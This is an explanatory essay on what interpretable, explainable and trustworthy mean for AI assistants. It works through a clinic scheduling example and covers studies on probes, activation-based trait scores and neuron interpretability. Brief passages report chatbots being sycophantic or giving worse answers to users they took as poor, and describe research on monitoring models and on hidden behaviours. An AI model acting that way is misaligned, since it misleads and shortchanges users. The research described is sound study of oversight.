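# Interpretable, explainable and trustworthy AI as design goals for assistants that people operate

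## What interpretable, explainable and trustworthy mean

An AI assistant is a computer system that answers questions, gives advice or carries out tasks for a person. Most of today's assistants run on a language model. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model as a neural network that learns general patterns of language from large collections of text. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps, called parameters, are learned in training rather than written by programmers. A large model has billions of parameters, so developers who can inspect every one may still be unable to follow how the model produced a given sentence.

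An assistant's operator is the person who directs it, watches its work and can stop or correct it. Designers who want to serve operators well are told to make assistants interpretable, explainable and trustworthy. These terms have different meanings, though they are often used interchangeably. A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its inner workings. A system is explainable if it can give a person an understandable account of an output, whether or not anyone can read the model behind it. A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for a stated task and there is evidence that it does.

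The person who operates a system is often not the person affected by the result. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles around a machine learning system, including operators, who enter the inputs and receive the outputs; executors, who make decisions informed by those outputs; and decision-subjects, whom the decisions affect. In their medical scenario, a doctor operates a diagnostic tool and the patient is the decision-subject. They found it debatable who the executor is, since the doctor recommends a treatment but the patient makes the final choice. Operators need to know whether they asked the right question and what to pass on, while decision-subjects want to know why the decision went as it did, perhaps to contest it. These interests can conflict. For example, a lender may worry that an applicant who understands the scoring model too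 well will game it.

### One request at a clinic

To see how the terms differ, suppose a doctor at a small clinic needs Thursday afternoon free. The receptionist asks the clinic's scheduling assistant to clear it, and the assistant proposes moving twelve appointments to other days. Eleven are routine and can wait. The twelfth is a ten-minute wound check for a patient who had surgery last week, and the proposal delays it by two weeks. The receptionist, who is the operator, has a list of twelve names with new times and a button to approve them. The patients, who are the decision-subjects, never see the assistant.

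If the assistant were interpretable, the receptionist could read the rule behind the list. Suppose the rule gives the longest appointments the earliest free slots and then fits in the short ones. She could apply it to each name herself. She could also see that it ignores the reason for a visit, and so predict that it will misplace short, urgent visits next month too.

If the assistant were explainable, each name would come with a sentence or two of explanation. Next to the wound check, she might read that the new date was the next free slot with the same doctor. She could take that in more quickly than a rule, and it concerns the patient in front of her. But it explains only one output, and she can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the new date.

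Trustworthiness would add information that is not on the screen. Suppose the supplier had run the assistant on a thousand past rescheduling requests, and nurses who checked the results found that it had delayed an urgent visit in four of them. The receptionist would then know roughly how closely to check the assistant's work and what kind of mistake to look for, but not whether today's list contains one.

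None of this lets her drag the wound check back to Wednesday or reverse the whole batch after approving it. Those abilities are part of human control, a separate goal with its own advocates.

| Goal | What it is a property of | Who must supply it | How to check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | The model itself | The designer, by choosing a readable form | Ask a person to work out the output for a new case from the model alone | The rule is too long to follow, or it is readable and wrong |
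| Explainable | The system, for a given audience | The designer, and then the system at each output | Test whether readers understand the account and, separately, whether it is faithful | The account is plausible but does not report what produced the output, or its readers cannot use it |
| Trustworthy | The system, for a stated task | The developer and whoever tests the system, with evidence | Trials, error records and monitoring in use | The evidence comes from other tasks or conditions, or from an older version |

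### How the goals come apart

The clinic's rule is readable, but it sends a surgical patient to the back of the queue. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a similar problem with real medical data, in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Anyone can read "asthma, therefore lower risk", and it was correct about the records, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have lost the treatment that made the prediction true.

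A system can explain its behavior fluently even if nobody can interpret how it works. Lipton describes a system built from two models. One learned to choose actions in a game, and the other learned to explain strategy in words, with rewards for matching explanations that human players had given. Its explanations may sound like a good player's and still not describe why the first model acted as it did. A single language model can have the same problem, since it can produce an answer and a reason for it in the same stretch of text.

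Some devices deserve reliance without any explanation of how they work. A pacemaker's wearer isn't told the reason for each pulse, and few wearers could understand its circuitry. The testing behind the device and the institutions that oversee it justify their reliance. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) makes the same point about prescribed drugs, which people take because they trust the doctor, the manufacturer and the health system's controls.

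The goals are separate but related. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk management framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that a transparent system need not be accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to determine whether an opaque system has these qualities. Seeing inside a system is one way to gather evidence about it, though other evidence is enough for the pacemaker.

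### Conflicting usage

Researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" in incompatible ways. Lipton's paper, the usual starting point, argues that interpretability "is not a monolithic concept" and divides it into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from a trained model.

Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the learning procedure, for instance well enough to prove that training will settle on a single solution. A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model, which multiplies each input by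 a weight and adds up the results, has a well-understood training procedure, but if it has thousands of heavily engineered inputs, no one can simulate it or say what its parts mean. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, since a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Later writers defined the terms in different ways. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reserves "interpretable" for models that designers have constrained so that people can read them, and uses "explainable" for the practice of building a second model to account for an unreadable first one. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for NIST, defines an explanation as a description of how an output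 came about, and an interpretation as what that output means to the person who has to act on it. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. For a tool that advises doctors on antibiotics, the explanation would list the weight of each symptom and show how they combine into a 5 to 10 percent chance of bacterial infection. The interpretation would be that antibiotics will almost certainly not help, may cause side effects, and could harm others by promoting resistance. The 2023 framework, which NIST is now revising, keeps this division. In it, explainability concerns "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it did and what the decision means to the user.

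NIST's definitions are nearly the reverse of Rudin's. The clinic's readable scheduling rule is clearly interpretable by Rudin's definition, but under NIST's it serves explainability, because it shows how the system works. If the clinic's contract said the system "must be interpretable", the supplier could deliver the rule and cite Rudin, or deliver a plain note on what the new timetable means for Thursday's patients and cite NIST.

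The international standards bodies ISO and IEC no longer separate interpretability from explainability. Their technical specification (ISO/IEC, 2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" and puts everything under "explainability". It keeps a narrower term, intrinsic interpretability, for a model whose own structure holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible way. It also warns that access to the structure is not enough, since a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds some researchers separating the two words and others using them interchangeably. Many researchers also do not define their aims. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and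 2024. Only 11 percent of the papers formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. The figure is rough, since the model's answers matched the researchers' on 88 percent of the 25 they checked by hand, but it is low enough that this matters little.

From here on, a model is "interpretable" if a person can read its own working, which is roughly Rudin's sense and ISO/IEC's intrinsic interpretability. "Explainable" is broader here than in Rudin's usage and covers any understandable account of an output, including one that a language model writes about its own answer. A good explanation includes what NIST calls interpretability, the meaning of an output for the user. This usage separates whether anyone can read the mechanism from whether the operator gets a usable account, because the answers usually differ for current assistants. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that language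 models have no known form that is interpretable by design, so methods applied after training are often the only ones available.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated reliance

"Trustworthy" describes a system, whereas trust is an attitude of the person using it and may or may not be deserved. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as whether the person follows the system's output or overrides it. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill. The receptionist may have little trust in the assistant and still approve its list because the phone is ringing. A questionnaire about trust therefore does not show what people will do, and neither their answers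 nor their behaviour shows whether the system deserved their trust.

Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Underreliance means rejecting a system when it is right, as in the paper mills they describe, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. Calibrated reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) call this appropriate reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and stress that it depends on telling good advice from bad case by case.

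The clinic example shows why the case-by-case part matters. If the receptionist approves all twelve moves, she is right 92 percent of the time without exercising any judgement. If she rejects all twelve, she avoids the one harmful move but loses eleven sound ones. Her reliance is calibrated only if she approves the eleven sound moves and rejects the wound-check move. A study that counts how often people agree with an assistant, or how often the final decision is right, can therefore miss whether they can tell sound suggestions from harmful ones. Studies that measure this directly are still fairly scarce. Raees and Papangelis kept 22 of 729 search results after requiring peer review, human participants and an objective measure of appropriate reliance.

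*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists agree that trust and trustworthiness are specific to particular tasks. The receptionist could reasonably trust the assistant with routine check-ups but not with patients fresh from surgery. Many philosophers would object to the word "trust" here, because they hold that trusting someone is relying on them "plus some extra factor", as *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) reports. The same paper doubts that a mere tool can have the commitments that would make it trustworthy in that stricter sense. Lee and See's less demanding notion is enough for an operator deciding whether to press a button.

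It leaves open what the confidence should be about. Lipton observes that if trust were only confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model would be trustworthy and interpretability would add nothing. But someone who hands over control also has reason to care which cases the model gets wrong. If the model makes mistakes only where people do too, and is usually right where they are right, handing over control makes results no worse on average. If it fails on cases that a person would get right, as the assistant does with the wound check, keeping a person in charge may always have some benefit, however good the model's overall score.

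## The case for assistants whose working can be read

An operator who can read a model's working can check how it reached an output, predict where it will fail and fix the cause. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions designers should build interpretable models from the start instead of attaching explanations to models nobody can read.

### Rudin's argument

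A black box is a model that people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Developers often explain one by training a second, simpler model to imitate it. If the imitation matched the black box on every possible input, people could use the readable model instead. So if they still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree on 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10 percent, and an operator looking at a single case cannot tell whether its explanation is right.

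A model that imitates another model's outputs may still misrepresent how that model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that used race could reproduce the scores quite well even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. Rudin argues that a readable score would have shown whether COMPAS depended on race, which the journalists' model could not do.

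The argument is about explanations that stand in for a whole model. A sentence about one output, like the note beside the wound check at the clinic, isn't meant to reproduce the assistant's behaviour on other appointments, so it could be true even if the assistant remains a black box. The problem is that the receptionist has nothing to check the sentence against.

She might accept that if the black box made far fewer mistakes. Rudin calls this supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of previous visits). On such data, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the columns properly. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, yet a model with three if-then rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest just as accurately.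 In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) make the same claim for many fields but treat computer vision as an exception, where neural networks lead.

Reading a model can also improve it. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, then reprocessing the data.

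Short, readable models have two further advantages for the people who operate them. A short model leaves less room for typing errors. If a clerk gets 1 percent of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. Operators can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could see how the score was calculated would know to weigh the charge separately.

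Rudin has worked in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and reports never having found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. This is one researcher's experience, though broad, and nearly all of it concerns predicting a number or a category from a table. Some of an assistant's tasks are of this kind, including the clinic's rescheduling.

### A points score for the clinic

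Rudin and Carlson describe scoring systems, which are models that have few inputs and give each a whole number of points. Doctors use one called ATRIA to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Anyone can add up such a score on paper.

Suppose the clinic's supplier replaces the old scheduling rule with a scoring system, whose points it derived from the clinic's past reschedulings. The assistant still has to move all twelve of Thursday's appointments, but those with the highest scores now get the earliest new slots.

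| Feature of the appointment | Points |
|---|---|
| It lasts 30 minutes or more | 3 |
| The clinic has moved it before | 2 |
| The patient's prescription runs out within a month | 2 |
| The patient had surgery in the past 14 days | 1 |

Four of the twelve appointments come out like this:

| Appointment | Original score | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes review, 40 minutes, moved before | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
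| Travel vaccine advice, 30 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| Blood pressure check, 10 minutes, prescription ends in three weeks | 2 | 2 |
| Wound check, 10 minutes, surgery last week | 1 | 8 |

The assistant ranks the wound check last, and the receptionist can find out why in a few seconds. Recent surgery adds one point and a long appointment adds three, so anyone with a half-hour booking goes ahead of a patient with a fresh wound. She may even be able to guess why surgery counts for so little. If patients with wounds usually phoned and persuaded the clinic to give them an early slot, its rescheduling records would contain few signs that they were urgent.

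The receptionist asks a nurse what weight recent surgery should have. Six points would put the wound check first on this list, but a long review that the clinic had already moved, for a patient about to run out of medicine, would score 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 and still go ahead of it. Eight points would put every patient with recent surgery ahead of every patient without it, on any future list. The nurse can be certain of this without running a test, because the other features add up to at most seven. She can also see the drawback, which is that someone who had a mole removed twelve days ago would get the same eight points. The table has no row for a newly found lump, so the receptionist knows she has to look out for those herself.

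An explanation of the single output would have helped the receptionist and the nurse much less. "Next free slot with the same doctor" might have led the receptionist to move one patient by hand, but it would not have shown either of them which number to change.

### What happened when people read the model

The clinic story depends on the receptionist noticing the bad weight. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. Some saw a model with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and others saw one with eight. In each group, half the participants saw the model's weights and half saw a black box. The researchers adjusted the models to give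 the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model looked. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those with the clear two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments than other participants did, although everyone would have done better by copying it.

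The last apartment was chosen to make the models err, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced it far too high, at $1.5 million. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people with a black box. Those with the clear two-input model estimated $1.48 million on average, almost the model's own figure. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

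People who could see the weight that caused the error did worse than those who couldn't, which counts against the view that a readable model protects its operator.

Much of the reply comes from the later experiments. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harm did not appear. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model again corrected less when there was no message, but when it was shown, both groups corrected more and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. If so, designers can deal with the problem by flagging unusual cases or by asking for the operator's own judgement first.

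This reply deals with the harm but does not show a benefit. Even with the warning message, people who could read the model caught its error no better than people who could not. The rest of the defence has to rest on repair, which the experiments did not include. Participants could see that each bathroom added $350,000, but they could only override one price at a time. The clinic's nurse can change the weight, which improves every later list. The participants were also laypeople who spent a short session with an unfamiliar model, so we don't know whether someone who used the same score every day would spot a bad weight. Until someone tests that, the evidence for readable models is better for the people who maintain a system than for those who approve its outputs one by one.

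### Building an assistant from readable parts

A points score can rank appointments, but it cannot be used to interpret a request such as "clear Thursday, but don't move anyone who sounded worried on the phone". One response is to divide the work among AI components with jobs so narrow that a person can easily grasp what each one is for and how it works. Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) propose this for railways, power grids and air traffic control in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*. They call the components interpretable primitives, and the operator directs them by choosing strategies and setting priorities.

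Dettling and colleagues break a job into tasks and subtasks to find suitable pieces. Starting with the smallest, they rate each on whether its purpose is clear, whether a person can follow how it gets from inputs to result, and whether its size suits the way people combine steps. If a subtask rates poorly, they move up a level and try again. For a railway controller dealing with a blocked line, "select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor candidate because it involves several unstated trade-offs. "Identify trains affected by the disruption" at a given place and time is a good one because a controller can state which data it needs and which rule it applies.

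In the clinic, one component might list Thursday's appointments, another find free slots and a third add up the points, while the receptionist decides what matters most. This design involves her in the decision instead of having her just press a button. Dettling and colleagues have proposed it but have not built it or tested it with operators. Their criteria also require only that people can follow the process, "without needing to understand the internal AI mechanism", so a component could contain a language model whose working nobody can read.

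### Reading one property of a language model

Researchers can read particular properties from a language model's internal activity, though nobody can read the whole model as the nurse reads the points table. As the model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations at one point and estimates whether some property is present, for instance whether the model is treating the user as a teenager.

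A common type of probe uses the formula p = σ(x·θ), where x is the list of activations and θ is a list of weights of the same length, which the probe learns from labelled examples. The dot product x·θ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns that total into a number between 0 and 1, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the property is present. Apart from σ, the arithmetic is the same as in the points score. But there may be thousands of weights, and the individual activations have no obvious meaning, so a person reads the probe's output rather than its working.

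Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to show people how a chatbot was modelling them. Their prototype, TalkTuner, ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model with 5,120 activation values per token at each layer. To get labelled examples, they had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user played a role, such as an older adult or someone with little schooling. They then appended "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for gender and other attributes) to each conversation and trained the probes on the last token's activations.

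A probe can detect information that the model holds but never uses. To test whether the model used what their probes detected, Chen and colleagues pushed its activations in the direction associated with one type of user and looked at whether the answers changed. They asked 30 questions for each attribute, once for each of two opposite types of user, and had GPT-4 match each answer to its setting. To push the activations, they trained a second set of probes, which were slightly worse at reading the attributes but better at changing the answers.

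| Attribute | Accuracy of the reading probes | Success in changing answers with the control probes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% |

Some of the changes were troubling. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

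### A dashboard of the chatbot's picture of its user

TalkTuner displays the four attributes beside the chat, each with a percentage, and lets the user fix any of them at a chosen value and get a new answer. Chen and colleagues tried it with 19 people, who asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window, then one with the display, then one with the display and the controls.

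The probes did worse with real people than with role-played users. After six turns of conversation, the display was right about age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent). There were only 11 women and 8 men, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but several women noticed it and were frustrated.

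A dashboard can accurately show what a chatbot assumes about a user even when the assumption is wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses. The dashboard showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman, which explained the suggestions, and he could correct this with a click. Participants also used the controls to look for bias. When the same man set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the ten-day Maldives itinerary he had asked for to eight days. A woman found that she got better answers when the dashboard listed her as male, which justifiably lowered her trust in the chatbot.

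An operator would want to know these things and could not have learned them from the chat window alone. The study is small, though, and most participants were students or researchers. It recorded what they noticed and how they felt, but not whether they ended up with better outfits or itineraries.

### A score for the chatbot's own behaviour

Later displays turned from the user to the model. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, scored a chatbot on traits such as empathy and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) with this formula:

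s = a·v / |v|²

- a is the list of activations at the last token of the user's message, just before the model starts to reply.
- v is a list of the same length that represents the trait. To find it for sycophancy, the researchers averaged the activations from sycophantic replies, did the same for honest replies, and subtracted the second average from the first.
- a·v is the dot product, which is large when a and v point in similar directions.
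- |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- s is the score, which measures how far a extends in the direction of v, in multiples of v's own length.

Real lists have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If v = (3, 4), then |v|² = 9 + 16 = 25. If a = (5, 0), then a·v = 15 and s = 15/25 = 0.6, so the model's state extends six tenths of the length of v in the trait's direction. If a = (−5, 0), then s = −0.6, so the state points towards the opposite trait. The researchers rescaled the scores before displaying them so that users could compare traits.

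An interface can show this score before the reply appears, and the score may reveal a tendency that isn't apparent from the wording. Whether it measures sycophancy in the ordinary sense depends on which replies were used to compute v and how accurate the score is in other conversations.

The same team had already tried a version of the idea in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025). Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted which traits those instructions would produce. About half then saw a circular chart of the chatbot's trait scores before they chatted with it. People's predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy.

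Some of those misjudgements may reflect errors in the scores. The researchers tested the scores on instructions written to express a trait at five levels. The level explained between 73 and 90 percent of the variation in the score for traits such as empathy and formality, but only 56 to 57 percent for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34 percent for hallucination (making things up). For these last three traits, a gap between the score and a person's prediction could come from an error in either.

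The chart had little effect on what people did. Those who saw it revised their instructions about as often as those who didn't (1.64 versions against 1.58) and ended up with similar chatbots. They were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, but they reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards, 5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale (p = .042, d = 0.46 standard deviations). This is weak evidence, since the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups. If the effect is real, it should worry designers, because people trusted the chatbot more without having improved it or understood it better.

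The 2026 experiment tested people's judgement more directly. Each of the 246 participants held two ten-minute conversations with a chatbot, the first without any display. In the second, 81 people again had no display, 85 saw a fixed chart of the chatbot's traits at the start, and 80 saw a chart that changed with every message, along with a history of each trait and a cue when one changed sharply. Afterwards they rated the chatbot on six traits, and the researchers measured how far the ratings were from its average internal scores.

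Participants' ratings were closer to the chatbot's scores with either display than with none (d = −0.36, where the minus sign means less error), and closer with the changing display than with the fixed one (d = −0.32). Both effects are modest, and the second was not significant when the researchers compared ratings with the chatbot's first or last score instead of the average. Only participants without a display grew more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, and their accuracy did not justify the increase.

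Karny and colleagues compared people's ratings with the same internal score that the displays showed, so a participant could improve by learning to repeat the chart. They respond that people had to combine readings from a whole conversation, which takes more than copying a number. That answers the objection about simple copying, but it doesn't establish whether the score describes how the chatbot behaved.

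One participant ignored the display, read the replies and rated the chatbot as highly empathetic, although its empathy score had been negative on every turn. The researchers counted this as a large error, but someone who reads kind replies and calls them kind has made no obvious mistake about behaviour. In the first conversation, when no one had a display, people's ratings after ten minutes of chat were also further from the scores than their predictions had been beforehand. The replies may have concealed the model's real tendencies, as the researchers believe, or the scores may have drifted away from anything a reader would recognise. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the scores with independent ratings of the replies. The paper's validation instead showed that the scores closely followed the strength of a trait that the researchers had asked for in the chatbot's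 instructions.

### How far people can read large models now

Probes and behaviour scores each measure a property that someone chose in advance. To read a model more generally, researchers would need to understand its parts, starting with its neurons, the small units that respond to patterns in their input and pass a signal on. Researchers largely gave up on reading neurons one by one because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

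In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and helped publish some of the original examples. In an early audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Goodfire researchers treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. They estimated that about 90 percent of these halves had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had counted about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

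Much of the apparent muddle, on this account, comes from neurons taking on related jobs during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which does not contain the string "iy". Its jobs seem unrelated without knowing how they developed. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that people can predict when they will fire.

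Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in an Anthropic programme, reached a compatible result by another route. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, so many must be changed before the model gets the fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally stand for related concepts.

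Not everyone accepts the optimistic reading. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be right, because someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still have almost no idea how millions of them combine to produce a particular reply.

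The connections between the parts are also hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe strong connections between components that are never active together. A reader who assumed that such a connection mattered would infer a function that the model does not have. Turner and colleagues studied a model with a single layer, and they still call reading a network like a computer program an "ambitious hope". In Lipton's terms, the neuron findings are progress towards a decomposable model, whose parts have meanings, but they do not make the model simulatable. It would need to be close to simulatable for an operator to foresee its next mistake, as the nurse can with the points score. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum essay by testingthewaters (2026), adds that nobody outside the leading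 laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished designs.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how models work, but now gives priority to uses that could help safety within about 18 months, such as catching unwanted behaviour as it happens (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less text for people to check. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested selected neurons for this kind of monitoring and found that they detected harmful text better than keyword search, but still usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were more useful to auditors, helping them find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

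## The case for assistants that explain themselves

Nobody yet understands the inner workings of a large language model well enough to predict its next mistake. Researchers who put explanation first think operators can't wait for that to change. The receptionist has to approve or reject a list today, and a patient may want to dispute a new date. Both need reasons, and a system can give reasons even if people still can't understand how it works. Designers can also fit an explanation to the person who asks. A nurse and a patient can get different accounts of the same decision, whereas the clinic's points table is the same for everyone.

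### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, drew up a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that it aimed to create AI systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. For trust to be appropriate, explanations should lower people's confidence in bad outputs as well as raise it in good ones.

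*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective researchers, divides the subject into explainable models, the interface that presents explanations, and the psychology of explanation. Gunning's 2017 update of the same title lists six questions that users have about a system: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

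Users can learn from an explanation of an output why the system did one thing and not another. They might learn more from test results about when it succeeds or fails, and they need some kind of control to correct an error. Explanations alone therefore can't provide everything on DARPA's list.

When the programme ended, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed its successes and failures in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. They describe the goal as helping end users to understand, trust and "effectively manage" AI systems. An explanation that users find clear meets that standard only if it also helps them run the system better, and it takes experiments to show whether it does.

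### Explaining one decision with numbers

Suppose the clinic has replaced its points score with an assistant built on a language model. The receptionist again asks it to clear the doctor's Thursday afternoon. It moves eleven appointments to other days but keeps the wound check on Thursday and switches it to the nurse. The plan is sensible, but it isn't quite what she asked for, and she wants to know why.

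To decide which visits to keep, the assistant uses a model that nobody can read. The model estimates each visit's urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and the assistant keeps any visit that scores at least 0.50. Two facts about this patient affect the score: she had surgery last week, and she phoned the clinic on Monday. The model would give 0.10 with neither fact, 0.30 with the surgery alone, 0.20 with the phone call alone and 0.60 with both.

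An attribution divides an output among the inputs that led to it. Here it must divide 0.50, the difference between 0.60 and 0.10. This is awkward because the surgery adds 0.20 if the patient didn't phone and 0.40 if she did. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value to divide a team's winnings among its members. It adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the amount each fact adds.

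| Order of adding the facts | Credit to the surgery (A) | Credit to the phone call (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery, then phone call | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Phone call, then surgery | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The surgery gets 0.30 and the phone call gets 0.20, which add up to the full 0.50. For a model with n inputs, the credit φᵢ of input i is:

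φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- S is a group of inputs that leaves out i. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.
- |S| is the number of inputs in the group.
- v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is what i adds to that group.
- The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always 1/2.

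A model with 20 inputs has 1,048,576 possible groups of inputs, so software often estimates the credits instead of working through every group. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a popular method for this. Designers also have to decide how to represent a missing input. They might fill the gap with values from other patients, for example, and the credits can depend on which patients they choose.

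Shapley credits are easy to misread. The score would fall by 0.30 if the patient had not phoned, but a receptionist who sees "phone call: 0.20" could reasonably expect it to fall by only 0.20. The two facts together add 0.20 more than they do separately, and the method splits that extra amount equally between them, so the credits alone do not show that the combination matters.

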